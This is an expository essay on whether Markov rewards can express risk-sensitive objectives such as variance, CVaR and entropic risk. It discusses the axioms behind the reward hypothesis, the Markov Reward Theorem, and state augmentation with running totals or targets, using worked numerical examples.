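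The argument weakens as training improves. Under the reward of 0 for right actions and −1 for wrong ones, without discounting, an expected return of −0.01 means the agent makes a mistake in at most 1% of its runs, so its return distribution is close to the best policy's. How much the remaining mistakes matter depends on the risk measure. If every run without a mistake returns 1 and every run with one returns 0, mistakes in 1% of runs lower the mean only to 0.99 but lower CVaR at α = 0.05 to 0.8.

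The case for the weak standard is that only the resulting behaviour affects anyone. If training finds the best policy, it makes no difference whether the reward ranked the tenth-best policy above the eleventh. Abel and colleagues describe a classical view in which two rewards are equivalent if they have the same optimal policies. They also distinguish using reward to define a task from using it as "bread crumbs" that make the task easier to learn. A designer using reward in the second way may deliberately change the order of the inferior policies.

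In one of their experiments, a Markov reward meets the weak standard for cautious behaviour. In the grid with the fire, the agent slips sideways 35% of the time. They chose two extremely cautious policies, which never step towards the fire from a neighbouring square and rely on slips to get past it, and computed a Markov reward that makes both optimal. With this reward, a standard learning algorithm called Q-learning quickly found one of the two policies. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it settled on slightly different behaviour. The cautious reward had an advantage because the experimenters had designed it to make those two policies optimal.

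The appropriate standard therefore depends on what the reward is for. The weak one is enough for a designer who already has a good policy and wants to train an agent to follow it. But if the designer hopes the agent will discover how to handle risk, the reward has to correctly compare policies nobody has thought of yet, so the strong standard is more appropriate.

### One environment or all of them

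A designer can also relax the requirement by fitting the reward to a single environment. Skalse and Abate call a reward "contingently equivalent" to an objective if both rank policies the same way under one set of transition probabilities, and "robustly equivalent" if they do so under every set. They introduce these terms for tasks such as "always be able to return to the start", but the distinction matters for risk too. Subramani and colleagues use an intermediate standard that requires a suitable specification for every environment but lets the specification differ between environments.

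Tree-shaped environments are the easiest case. The state reveals the whole history, so a Markov reward can express entropic risk by the strong standard. Every deterministic history-dependent policy also becomes stationary, so if coin-and-choice has separate junctions for heads and tails, a reward of 0 or −1 can make reverse the only optimal policy at λ = 4. In a finite tree, the mean-variance objective and CVaR always have a deterministic optimal policy because both are convex, and a Markov reward can therefore single out one of their best policies.

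Markov rewards still can't reproduce their full orderings of policies. In the version with separate junctions, suppose the agent always takes 1 after tails, and takes 1 after heads with probability a. At λ = 4, this policy scores 1 when a = 0, and 0.5 both when a = 1/2 and when a = 1. Under a Markov reward, the expected return changes at a constant rate as a increases, so it can't fall between a = 0 and a = 1/2 and then be the same at a = 1/2 and a = 1. For CVaR, no Markov reward reproduces the full ordering in the earlier example where the better choice on heads depended on the plan for tails, and that example was already a tree.

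Even in a tree, the rewards that work may depend on the probabilities. The junctions are still separate and λ is still 4, but now the coin lands heads with probability h. Reverse still scores 1, while "always take 1" scores 1 + h − 4h(1 − h), which is higher when h is above 3/4. The right action after heads is therefore 0 with a fair coin and 1 with a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. But under a Markov reward, the best action at the heads junction is the same whatever the chance of getting there, so a reward that is right for one coin is wrong for the other.

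This is an instance of a theorem by Abel and colleagues that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that suits them all. They conclude that the designer must know precisely which environment the agent will face. With entropic risk in a tree, the designer needs to know less, because the change in utility at each step depends only on the path, not on its probability. The same rewards work whatever the coin's bias, as long as the two branches stay separate.

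## What do the theorems on the reward hypothesis say about risk?

Since 2019, several papers have derived conditions that an agent's preferences must meet to be expressible as expected reward. The two that matter most for risk are independence and the memoryless axiom, under which putting the same transition in front of two futures never changes which one the agent prefers. Variance and CVaR violate independence, most concave utilities violate the memoryless axiom, and entropic risk without discounting satisfies both.

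### A discount for each state and action

Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, asked what form utility must take for a rational agent that acts over time. The agent has preferences over "prospects", each of which is a starting state together with a policy to follow from there, and over lotteries between prospects. These preferences must not depend on what happened earlier. Pitis imposes versions of the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and adds three more:

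- The agent is indifferent between two policies that produce the same process from the starting state.
- The agent ranks plans for what follows an action in the same way just before the action and just after it. This is dynamic consistency.
- Following a policy for n steps and then switching to another becomes as good as never switching, as n grows.

The result is that utility must satisfy

U(s,a,Π) = r(s,a) + Γ(s,a) E[U(s′,Π)],

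where Π is the policy after the first action and Γ(s,a) is a positive discount that can differ between state-action pairs. The proof takes a few lines. Just after the action, the agent ranks plans by their expected utility over the possible next states. Dynamic consistency forces it to rank them in the same way just before. Two expected utilities that rank all lotteries identically differ only by a constant and a positive scale, so the constant becomes the reward and the scale becomes the discount.

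The argument doesn't require Γ to be the same everywhere, and Pitis gives an example where it can't be. A walker follows one of three parallel paths along a cliff forever, with utilities of 100 for the low path, 0 for the middle and 50 for the high one. The walker can also jump down a level at any time, which creates more routes, each with its own utility. With a fixed discount of 0.9, the utilities of the other routes imply −30 for the low path and −20 for the middle one. This puts the two paths in the wrong order, as does every other fixed discount below 1.

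Γ can also exceed 1. Earlier economists ruled this out by assuming that every conceivable sequence of events has a bounded utility. Pitis replies that the agent needs no preferences about impossible sequences, such as a chess game in which White repeats the same opening pawn move forever. Under entropic risk, a reward of −1 at β = 1 corresponds to a discount of e, or about 2.72. If the task continues with probability c after each such step, Pitis's last axiom requires ec to be below 1, so c must be below 1/e. Beyond that same limit, the entropic risk of the task becomes −∞.

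A fixed discount is still enough if only the best policy has to match the preferences. Pitis proves that, for any γ below 1, the reward U*(s,a) − γE[U*(s′)] makes the right stationary policy optimal and gives it the right value. Here U* is the utility of acting optimally from then on. This reward can still reverse the ordering of worse policies, and the designer needs to know U* beforehand.

### From inexpressible tasks to the memoryless axiom

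In 2021, Abel and colleagues instead looked for tasks that no Markov reward can express. They proved that such tasks exist whether the designer specifies a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies or an ordering of trajectories. One of their examples has two states with the same two actions, and the agent should choose a different action in each state. Any Markov reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal also makes the other two optimal.

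Risk aversion can produce the same pattern. Under the mean-variance objective with λ = 1, a sure 1 has the same value as a fair gamble between 1 and 3. If a fair coin sends the agent to one of two states that both offer this choice, the agent does best by choosing the same option in both. Any Markov reward that makes both of these policies optimal also makes the two policies that choose different options in the two states optimal.

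Abel and colleagues studied how common inexpressible tasks are by drawing random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions, and testing 200 sets for each setting. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets are a poor model of anyone's attitude to risk, so the percentages don't apply to risk-sensitive tasks, but they do suggest that inexpressible tasks are not confined to contrived cases. Abel and colleagues also suspected that axioms could characterise all inexpressible tasks, and left this to future work.

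Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, supplied a simple set. Write t·A for the lottery that begins with transition t and continues with a future drawn from A. Their memoryless axiom is

A is at least as good as B exactly when t·A is at least as good as t·B.

The condition applies to trajectories of any length, and A and B must start in the state where t ends. Preferences satisfy both this condition and the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms exactly when some utility of the form u(t·τ) = r(t) + m(t)u(τ) represents them, where τ is the rest of the trajectory. The positive number m(t), called a "reward multiplier", corresponds to Pitis's Γ.

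Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh motivate the axiom by the Markov property. If the current state contains everything needed to predict the future, it seems reasonable that it also contains everything needed to compare futures. This inference is doubtful for risk. The can-collecting robot can predict its battery level without knowing how many cans it has. But if its designer values the square root of the total, whether the robot should gamble depends on that number.

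A plain sum of rewards, with m(t) = 1 throughout, requires a stronger axiom called additivity. Suppose two lotteries each contain, with the same probability, a part that begins with the same past. Under additivity, replacing this past with another never changes which lottery the agent prefers, even if the lotteries also differ elsewhere. Entropic risk violates this axiom. Suppose an agent with β = 1 can either raise its reward at the junction from 0 to 1 on one branch or raise a separate payoff from 0 to 0.5 on an equally likely branch. If tails came before the junction, raising the reward adds 0.632 to utility on its branch and raising the separate payoff adds 0.393 on the other, so the agent raises the reward. If heads came before, raising the reward adds only 0.233, so the agent raises the separate payoff.

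### The Markov Reward Theorem

Bowling and colleagues first posted *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* in December 2022 and last revised it on 3 December 2026. They consider preferences over probability distributions on finite histories and add one axiom to the usual four. They call it Temporal γ-Indifference, or Axiom 5. For each transition t there must be a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for all A and B,

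1/(1 + γ(t)) (t·A) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) B ~ 1/(1 + γ(t)) (t·B) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) A,

where ~ means that the agent is indifferent.

Each side is a biased coin toss between a future that comes after t and a future that comes immediately. The left side has A after t and B immediately, and the right side swaps them. The agent is indifferent to the swap if getting B instead of A after t matters γ(t) times as much as getting B instead of A now. This condition is demanding because the same γ(t) has to work for every A and B.

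Entropic risk passes this test. For example, let β = 1, let t be the heads transition with its reward of 1, and let A be taking 0 and B be taking 1. The required γ(t) is e⁻¹, or 0.368, so the two probabilities are 0.731 and 0.269. The left side always gives a total of 1, which has a utility of 0.632. The right side gives 2 with probability 0.731 and 0 otherwise, so its expected utility is 0.731 × 0.865, which is also 0.632.

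The Markov Reward Theorem states that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are a utility u, a reward r and a transition-dependent discount γ between 0 and 1 such that the agent always prefers the higher expected u, the empty history ε has u(ε) = 0, and

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

for every transition t and history h. The reward is unique except for its scale.

For the proof, the first four axioms provide an expected utility u, and adding a constant makes u(ε) = 0. Define r(t) as the utility of the history that consists of t alone. Now apply Axiom 5 with A = h and B = ε. The two sides must have equal expected utility, so

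(u(t·h) + γ(t)u(ε)) / (1 + γ(t)) = (r(t) + γ(t)u(h)) / (1 + γ(t)).

Multiplying by 1 + γ(t) and using u(ε) = 0 gives the formula. Conversely, averaging the formula over the histories in A gives u(t·A) − γ(t)u(A) = r(t). The same holds for B, so u(t·A) − γ(t)u(A) = u(t·B) − γ(t)u(B), which rearranges to Axiom 5.

This proof uses independence to turn an indifference between two coin tosses into an equation between two weighted averages. That step is invalid for variance and CVaR, so the proof can't be completed for them.

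Applying the formula repeatedly gives a history's utility as r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃) and so on. To compare policies, Bowling and colleagues assume that an agent prefers one policy to another if, from some step onwards, it always prefers the distribution over histories that the first policy has produced so far. This also covers tasks judged by average reward per step, because a policy with a higher average must eventually have a larger total. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) describe the assumption as natural but only one choice among several.

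Bowling and colleagues also give an algorithm that recovers r and γ from the preferences. It finds a transition's discount by comparing the utility of taking the transition once with that of taking it twice: γ(t) = u(t·t)/u(t) − 1. For heads under entropic risk, this gives 0.865/0.632 − 1 = 0.368, which is the correct discount. For tails, which has a reward of 0, the formula gives 0/0, so a designer would have to follow tails with a different future to find its discount.

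### Equivalence with the memoryless axiom

Given the first four axioms, Bowling and colleagues prove that Axiom 5 is equivalent to the memoryless axiom if γ(t) can be any nonnegative number. If u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A), a better future stays better after t. Conversely, if t never changes a ranking, then u(t·A) and u(A) rank all lotteries identically, so u(t·A) is a positive multiple of u(A) plus a constant. Pitis derives Γ by the same step.

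The equivalence needs a small correction at γ(t) = 0, a case that the proof leaves out. If t ends the task, all futures after it are equally good, which Axiom 5 allows. But the memoryless axiom would then require all futures to be equally good without t as well. Shakerinava and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem with an explicit exception for terminal events.

The memoryless axiom permits discounts above 1, which the Markov Reward Theorem does not. Undiscounted entropic risk therefore satisfies the axiom for any rewards, but it falls under the theorem only if no reward is negative.

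Without the first four axioms, the equivalence fails, as CVaR shows. A reward of 1 at the start raises every undiscounted CVaR by 1, so the memoryless axiom holds. But let t be a transition with a reward of 1, and let α = 1/2, A be a sure 0 and B be a sure 1. The left side of Axiom 5 is then a sure 1, while the right side gives 2 with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)) and otherwise 0. Their CVaRs are equal only if γ(t) = 1/3. If B is instead a sure 2 and γ(t) is still 1/3, the left side gives 1 with probability 3/4 and otherwise 2, for a CVaR of 1. The right side gives 3 with probability 3/4 and otherwise 0, for a CVaR of 1.5. So no single γ(t) satisfies Axiom 5 for both choices of B.

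### Which objectives satisfy which axiom

It is therefore more informative to test independence and the memoryless axiom separately than to test Axiom 5, which can fail because of either.

| Objective | Independence | Memoryless axiom |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return, γ above 0 | Satisfies: the score is an average | Satisfies: r + γE[G] rises with E[G] |
| Mean-variance, undiscounted | Violates: tossing a coin between tied options can lower the score | Satisfies: an earlier reward r adds r to every score |
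| CVaR, undiscounted | Violates: tossing a coin between tied options can lower the score | Satisfies: an earlier reward r adds r to every score |
| Entropic risk, undiscounted | Satisfies: it ranks lotteries by the average of −exp(−βG) | Satisfies: an earlier reward rescales exp(−βG) equally for every future |
| Entropic risk, discounted | Satisfies: it still ranks lotteries by an average | Violates: β becomes βγ one step later |
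| Other concave utilities, such as √G | Satisfies: the score is an average | Violates: caution depends on the reward so far |
| Mean-variance, discounted | Violates: tossing a coin between tied options can lower the score | Violates: λ becomes λγ one step later |

The last row follows from the mean-variance score of a return r + γG, which is r + γ(E[G] − λγVar(G)). Suppose λ = 1 and γ = 0.5, and the agent chooses between a sure 0.4 and a gamble that pays 0 or 2 with equal probability. If the payoff comes now, the sure option scores 0.4 and the gamble scores 0. If it comes one step later, the sure option scores 0.2 and the gamble, discounted to 0 or 1, scores 0.25. CVaR doesn't have this second problem, because the CVaR of r + γG is r plus γ times the CVaR of G. Discounted CVaR therefore still satisfies the memoryless axiom.

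A violation of independence is harder to repair than a violation of the memoryless axiom, because no choice of discount can give the preferences an expected-utility representation.

The requirements are even stricter when the discount is fixed. Ávila Pires and colleagues adapt Axiom 5 to this case as "Fixed Discount Indifference", which requires the same γ for every transition. Shakerinava and colleagues prove the corresponding theorem, even for preferences that violate continuity. Undiscounted entropic risk doesn't meet the requirements, because at β = 1 heads requires a discount of 0.368 and tails a discount of 1. Of the objectives in the table, only expected return meets them in general.

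### Is Axiom 5 the problem with variance?

Bowling and colleagues give a version of the coin-and-choice example with a large penalty on variance. They attribute its conflict with Markov rewards to "a violation of Axiom 5" and add that augmenting the state overcomes it.

Axiom 5 does fail, because no single γ(t) gives its two sides equal scores for every choice of A and B. With λ = 4, let t be heads, let A be taking 0, and let B be taking 1. The left side is a sure total of 1, which scores 1. The right side is a gamble between 2 and 0, which scores 1 only if γ(t) is about 0.062. Now let B be a fair coin toss between taking 1 and taking 0. At the same γ(t), the left side scores 0.86 and the right side scores −0.03.

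But the memoryless axiom holds here. Taking 1 is better than taking 0 when nothing precedes it, and a sure 2 is still better than a sure 1 after heads. Axiom 5 fails only because it compares mixtures, and the mean-variance objective also violates independence when comparing mixtures. At λ = 4, reverse scores 1 and "always take 1" scores 0.5. By independence, tossing a fair coin to choose between these two policies should be better than always taking 1, but it also scores 0.5.

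This limits what augmentation can do. If the state records how the coin landed, a Markov reward can make reverse the only optimal policy, so the remark is correct about the example's best policy. But no Markov reward can reproduce the full ordering, as was the case with separate junctions for heads and tails. The theorem concerns the whole preference relation, so the violation remains.

The remedy that Bowling and colleagues suggest does not fix variance. In the "objective goals" version of their theorem, the designer provides the rewards and may observe more than the agent does. Their appendix suggests weakening Axiom 5 so that it only has to hold once the state includes a finite memory. Axioms 1 to 4 stay as they are, and variance still violates independence. Missing memory is, however, the problem for discounted entropic risk, which satisfies independence and fails only the memoryless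 condition. Adding the step number to the state repairs it.

### Could different axioms allow for risk?

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 change the axioms. The 2025 theorem by Shakerinava and colleagues drops continuity but keeps independence and the memoryless axiom. Rewards become lists of numbers in order of priority, and the discount becomes a triangular matrix. These rewards can express one kind of caution. In the paper's example, an agent has a 10% chance of an unsafe outcome when it leaves certain states. It first maximises the probability of staying safe, and considers reward only when two routes are equally safe. This preference satisfies independence because the probability of an event is an average. The rewards still cannot express a penalty on the spread of returns.

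*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) instead narrows the scope of independence to allow for agents that receive a bonus for randomising their own actions. If independence applied to every coin toss, tossing a coin between two equally good actions could never be better than choosing either one, which would rule out the bonus. The paper applies independence only when nature picks between deterministic plans before the agent starts, so the agent's own randomisation is exempt.

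A similar move does not make CVaR satisfy all the axioms. In the earlier example, the agent plans to choose A or B on heads and gets a sure 3 on tails. The coin is part of the environment, so an exemption for the agent's own randomness doesn't help. A designer could go further and define the score of any lottery between plans as the average of the plans' CVaRs, which satisfies independence by construction but violates dynamic consistency. Before the toss, the plan with B has a CVaR of 1.8 and the plan with A has a CVaR of 1. If the toss is treated as a lottery between the two branches, the average of the branch CVaRs is 1.8 with B and 2 with A, so the ranking reverses. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* assumes dynamic consistency, as Pitis does, so redefining the lotteries only replaces one axiom violation with another.

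*History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) lets preferences depend on the full history and replaces the usual average over next states with a more general "risk aggregator", which may also depend on the history. Its central axiom requires the decision maker's current preferences to agree with its preferences once the next state is known. CVaR of the total return violates this axiom, even when preferences can depend on the history. In the example, whether the agent should choose A or B on heads depends on its plan for tails, so no single preference on heads can agree with both rankings made before the coin toss. Nested CVaR has the required recursive form, but it is a different objective from CVaR of the total return.

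### Is the reward hypothesis false?

Skalse and Abate's workshop paper, *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, argues that the hypothesis fails because it covers "all of what we mean by goals and purposes", yet no scalar Markov reward can express risk-averse tasks, which are natural and easy to describe. Bowling and colleagues neither affirm nor refute the hypothesis, but conclude that, under their interpretation of its terms, it holds exactly for goals that satisfy the five axioms.

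The two sides accept the same theorems, but for variance and CVaR they disagree about whether a preference that violates independence counts as a goal. Bowling and colleagues point out that people can behave irrationally while pursuing goals that they could state rationally. That is a good answer to experiments on how people choose between gambles. It is less convincing for the bank that has promised its regulator to limit its losses in the worst 5% of outcomes, because the bank's stated purpose itself violates independence.

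*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) makes a similar case from biology, with an animal that gathers food while keeping its risk within a survival budget. It concedes that a fixed formula can combine many drives into one number, and locates the problem in the budget. Suppose the animal accepts an expected danger of at most 0.1. A rich site with 10 units of food and a danger of 0.2 is then worse than a poor one with 4 units and a danger of 0.1. But if the animal stays safely at home half the time, the rich site offers an average of 5 units at a danger of 0.1, and the poor site only 2 units. The rich site is now better, and this reversal violates independence. Bowling and colleagues give a constrained task with the same reversal and conclude that such tasks do not always respect their notion of goals and purposes, while *Three Dogmas* treats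 the reversal as evidence against the hypothesis.

If "all" means every purpose that a person or institution might seriously adopt, the hypothesis is false, and defining goals to exclude the exceptions would make it true only by stipulation. The Markov Reward Theorem is still the more useful result for a designer, because it shows which purposes are safe to write as rewards. Skalse and Abate object in their later paper that the axioms are difficult to use in practice. That seems too pessimistic, at least for risk measures, since each entry in the table above takes one line to check. Their own theorem does assume less, because it requires only an ordering of single trajectories and no preferences over lotteries.

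The two sides also disagree about undiscounted entropic risk, but for a different reason. With nonnegative rewards it satisfies all five axioms, so by Bowling and colleagues' theorem a reward can express it. Skalse and Abate conclude that a reward can't, because they keep the discount fixed. The wording of the hypothesis doesn't settle this, since it mentions a "cumulative sum" but no discount. In the objective goals version, the designer multiplies the discounts into the rewards before the agent receives them, which produces a literal sum. But in coin-and-choice, the agent would then receive less for taking 1 after heads than after tails, so the signal would no longer be a Markov reward on the original states.

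## Can adding memory to the state restore a Markov reward?

In coin-and-choice, splitting the junction into one state for heads and one for tails lets a Markov reward express entropic risk. A designer can do something similar in any task by adding a record of the past to the state. To express an expected utility of the return, the record only needs to include the reward so far and, with discounting, the time. The same record is enough to find the best policies for CVaR and the mean-variance objective, but not to reproduce their orderings of policies.

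### Keeping a running total

Suppose there is no discounting, and let y be the total reward so far. The augmented state is the pair (s, y), and a reward of r changes y to y + r. Bäuerle and Rieder (2014), in *More Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, show that maximising E[u(G)] over a fixed number of steps is then an ordinary decision problem for any continuous, increasing utility u. The agent receives nothing until the end, when it receives u(y). With n steps left, the value of a pair is

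Vₙ(s,y) = maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) Vₙ₋₁(s′, y + r(s,a)), where V₀(s,y) = u(y).

The best action depends only on the current state, the running total and the number of steps left, so remembering more wouldn't help.

A designer who wants a reward at every step can use

r′((s,y),a) = u(y + r(s,a)) − u(y).

This is the change-in-utility reward from before, except that it needs only one number from the history. Its expected total is E[u(G)] − u(0) for every policy, so a Markov reward on the augmented state expresses any expected utility by the strong standard. Storing one number instead of the full history can save a lot of memory, since fifty steps with rewards of 0 or 1 allow more than a quadrillion reward sequences but only 51 totals.

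In some tasks the state already contains the running total. Bäuerle and Rieder give the example of a gambler who bets on a series of independent games, with the gambler's capital as the state. If the utility is a power of the final capital, such as its square root, the best fraction to bet doesn't depend on the capital or the number of games left. With a 60% chance of winning each game, a gambler with square-root utility bets 5/13 of the capital, or about 38%, every time, while one who maximises expected capital bets everything.

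With discounting, a reward at step t adds γᵗr to the running total, so the state also needs γᵗ. Ávila Pires and colleagues avoid this second number for some utilities by rescaling the total as they go. They keep a "stock" z, which starts at a value that the designer chooses, and update it by z′ = (z + r)/γ. This works for a utility f if there is a constant δ such that

f(γz) = δf(z) + (1 − δ)f(0) for every z.

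The reward is then δf(z′) − f(z) + (1 − δ)f(0), with δ as the discount. In the discounted sum of these rewards, the intermediate values of f cancel, and the total is f(z₀ + G) − f(z₀), where z₀ is the starting stock. CVaR needs f(z) = min(z, 0), for which δ is γ, and the mean-variance objective needs f(z) = −z², for which δ is γ².

### CVaR as a shortfall below a target

In the formula that Gagne and Dayan use, CVaR is the largest member of a family of expected utilities, one for each target b:

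h(b) = b − (1/α) E[max(b − G, 0)].

The expectation is the average shortfall of the return below b. Raising b slightly raises the first term by the same amount, and raises the average shortfall by that amount times the probability that G is below b. So h rises while this probability is less than α and falls once it is more than α, which puts the peak at the α-quantile q(α). Only the worst α fraction of outcomes can fall short of that target, so the average shortfall there is

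αq(α) − ∫₀^α q(u) du.

Substituting this into h gives (1/α) ∫₀^α q(u) du, which is the CVaR. R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev introduced this form in 2000. For the fair gamble between 0 and 2 at α = 3/4, h(b) is b/3 up to b = 2 and then falls, so its maximum is 2/3, the value found earlier by averaging the worst three quarters of outcomes.

The best CVaR is therefore a maximum over policies of a maximum over targets, and two maximisations can go in either order. Bäuerle and Ott (2011), in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria*, fix b first. For a fixed b the score is an expected utility, so they can solve an ordinary decision problem on the augmented state, and then they search over b. They record how much of the target remains instead of the running total, and update it from b to (b − r)/γ after a reward of r. (Their paper has costs instead of rewards,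 so its agent tries not to exceed a threshold.)

Recall the task in which a coin gives 2 for heads or 0 for tails, and the agent then chooses between a sure 1 and a fair gamble between 0 and 3. At b = 3, the agent still needs 1 after heads, and the sure 1 provides it. After tails it needs 3. The sure 1 would leave a shortfall of 2, but the gamble leaves an average shortfall of only 1.5. The agent therefore plays safe when ahead and gambles when behind, which is the best plan for CVaR at α = 1/2. Other targets give:

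| Target b | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest average shortfall | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| Score at α = 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Score at α = 1/4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −3 |

Bäuerle and Ott prove that a best target exists, but it can be hard to find. At α = 1/2 the score is flat between b = 1 and b = 2, so a search that makes small changes to b and stops when they bring no improvement can get stuck at b = 1. Ávila Pires and colleagues instead use a grid of targets and prove that a fine enough grid comes as close to the best CVaR as desired, provided its range is wide enough. They leave the choice of range to the designer of each application.

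Bäuerle and Ott point out that fixing the target also removes the time inconsistency of CVaR. In the earlier example, the agent plans to choose B (0 with probability 0.4, otherwise 3) on heads, but then switches to A (a sure 1). The target for the original plan is 3. After heads, A falls short of this target by 2 and B falls short by 1.2 on average, so an agent that remembers its target still chooses B.

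### Mean-variance as distance from a target

The mean-variance objective has a similar form. For any number c,

E[(G − c)²] = Var(G) + (E[G] − c)²,

and therefore

E[G − λ(G − c)²] = E[G] − λ Var(G) − λ(E[G] − c)².

The last term is never positive and is zero when c equals the mean return. So the mean-variance objective is the maximum over c of E[G − λ(G − c)²], which is an expected utility for each fixed c. The designer can again solve one ordinary problem for each c and keep the best result. According to Bäuerle and Ott, multi-period mean-variance problems were not solved with MDP methods until Li and Ng did so in 2000, because the variance itself has no straightforward recursion.

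Completing the square gives

G − λ(G − c)² = −λ(G − c − 1/(2λ))² + c + 1/(4λ),

so for fixed c the agent simply tries to get its return as close as possible to c + 1/(2λ). This explains why a mean-variance agent may throw away reward after good luck. Any return beyond the target counts against it.

In coin-and-choice with λ = 4, choosing c = 1 sets the target at 1.125. Totals of 0, 1 and 2 then have utilities of −4, 1 and −2. Since a total of 1 has the highest utility, it is best to take 0 after heads, when the total is already 1, and to take 1 after tails, when it is 0. So "reverse", the best policy for the mean-variance objective, is the only optimal policy under this reward.

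Here too, the search for c can stop at the wrong value. With c = 1.5, the best policy is "always take 1", which has a mean return of 1.5. If a designer guesses c = 1.5, then repeatedly solves the problem and resets c to the mean return of the solution, c will stay at 1.5. The designer will end up with "always take 1", which scores 0.5, even though "reverse" scores 1.

### The best policy but not the ordering

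Once c is fixed, the score is an expected utility, which the mean-variance objective is not. Suppose the agent always takes 1 after tails, and takes 1 after heads with probability q. At λ = 4, the scores are:

| q | 0 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True mean-variance score | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4375 | 0.5 |
| Score with c = 1 | 1 | 0.25 | −0.125 | −0.5 |
| Score with c = 1.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.5 |

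With c = 1, the best policy is correct, but q = 3/4 wrongly ranks above q = 1. With c = 1.5, those two are in the right order, but q = 0 ranks last instead of first. Each fixed c gives the correct score only to policies whose mean return is c, so ranking all policies would need a different c for each. No other reward on the augmented state would help, for the same reason as in the case with separate junctions for heads and tails.

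CVaR has the same problem with b. In the example with A and B, where the agent also chooses between a sure 1 and a sure 3 on tails, the scores at α = 1/2 are:

| Policy | True CVaR | b = 1 | b = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A on heads, 1 on tails | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| B on heads, 1 on tails | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| A on heads, 3 on tails | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B on heads, 3 on tails | 1.8 | 0.6 | 1.8 |

If the agent takes 1 on tails, A is the better choice on heads, and only the lower target gives that result. If the agent takes 3 on tails, B is the better choice on heads, and only the higher target gives that result.

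The reward recovered by augmenting the state is still more useful than the reward of 0 for right actions and −1 for wrong ones, which requires the designer to know the best policy beforehand. The designer needs only one number, the best target, and can find it by solving ordinary problems. A policy's score at a fixed target also never exceeds its true score, so if training at the best target brings a policy within 0.01 of the highest possible score, its true CVaR or mean-variance score is also within 0.01 of the best. This weakens the main argument for the strong standard, which is that training rarely finds the best policy.

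However, the right target depends on the environment. With the coin that lands heads 90% of the time, the best policy at λ = 4 has a mean return of 1.9, but a designer who keeps c = 1 still gets reverse.

Entropic risk does not have this difficulty, although it belongs to the same family. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz treat it and CVaR as cases of the "optimized certainty equivalent", which is the largest value, over all b, of b + E[v(G − b)] for some function v. The mean-variance objective has this form with v(x) = x − λx². For entropic risk, v(x) = (1 − exp(−βx))/β. Changing b then only rescales E[exp(−βG)] and adds a constant, so every b ranks the policies the same way, and a single reward on the augmented state is correct for every b.

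### The size of the augmented state

The running total can take a huge number of values. In Mannor and Tsitsiklis's puzzle about splitting whole numbers into two groups with equal sums, the search over c is easy, but each additional number can double the possible totals, so thirty numbers can produce about a billion. The puzzle remains manageable if the numbers are small, because many sequences of choices then lead to the same total. If rewards can take any value, the augmented state is continuous even when the original task has only a few states.

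Many researchers therefore prefer to record a risk level between 0 and 1 instead. They start from the definition of CVaR as the mean under the most pessimistic allowed reweighting of outcomes. Suppose the first step leads to state s with probability p(s), and reweighting changes this probability to w(s). Then

CVaR of G at level α = min over w of Σₛ w(s) × (CVaR of G from s at level αw(s)/p(s)),

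where the weights add up to 1 and no w(s) exceeds p(s)/α. The level changes from step to step. In the example with A and B, the agent keeps its plan after heads only if it raises the level from 1/2 to more than 0.6.

The formula is correct for a fixed policy. In 2015, Chow and colleagues adapted it to search for the best policy by choosing the best action separately for each state and risk level, and several later papers built on their algorithm. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) proves that this method can give the wrong answer, however finely the designer divides the risk levels.

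In the counterexample, α is 1/2 and the agent starts in one of two states with equal probability. In the first state, the agent chooses between a certain reward of 0 and a gamble that gives −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 otherwise. The second state gives a reward of 10. If the agent takes the certain 0, the worst half of the outcomes are all 0, so the CVaR is 0. If it gambles, the worst half consists of −50 with probability 0.2 and 10 with probability 0.3, so the CVaR is −14. The best possible CVaR is therefore 0, but the algorithm returns 4.

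The error comes from the order of the two choices. The agent must choose an action in the first state before the most pessimistic weighting is applied, but the algorithm lets the action change with the weights. If w is the weight on the first state, the sure 0 gives 10 − 10w, which falls to 0 when all the weight is on that state. But when w is above 0.6, the algorithm switches to the gamble, which gives 90w − 50 and is worth 40 at w = 1. The lowest value it finds is therefore 4, at w = 0.6, and no actual policy achieves this. Swapping a maximum over policies with a minimum over weights can change the result. Hau and colleagues show that recording the risk level does work for value at risk, which is a quantile of the return, because its formula maximises over levels and two maxima can be taken in either order.

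Entropic value at risk is the largest value, over all β, of entropic risk plus (log α)/β. A published method based on risk levels overestimates it even in a task with only one action. Searching over β is simpler, because fixing β leaves an ordinary entropic risk problem, which doesn't need a running total when there is no discounting.

*On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* traces the errors for CVaR to risk levels that contradict each other. In the counterexample, the algorithm's policy takes the sure 0 in the first state only if the risk level there is low. But once the agent takes the sure 0, the worst half of the outcomes consists entirely of visits to that state, which requires a risk level of 1. The paper proves that the value computed from risk levels is never below the policy's true CVaR, and is above it exactly when no consistent assignment of levels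 exists. An algorithm that maximises this value will therefore favour policies that it overestimates, whereas using a fixed target can only underestimate a policy's CVaR.

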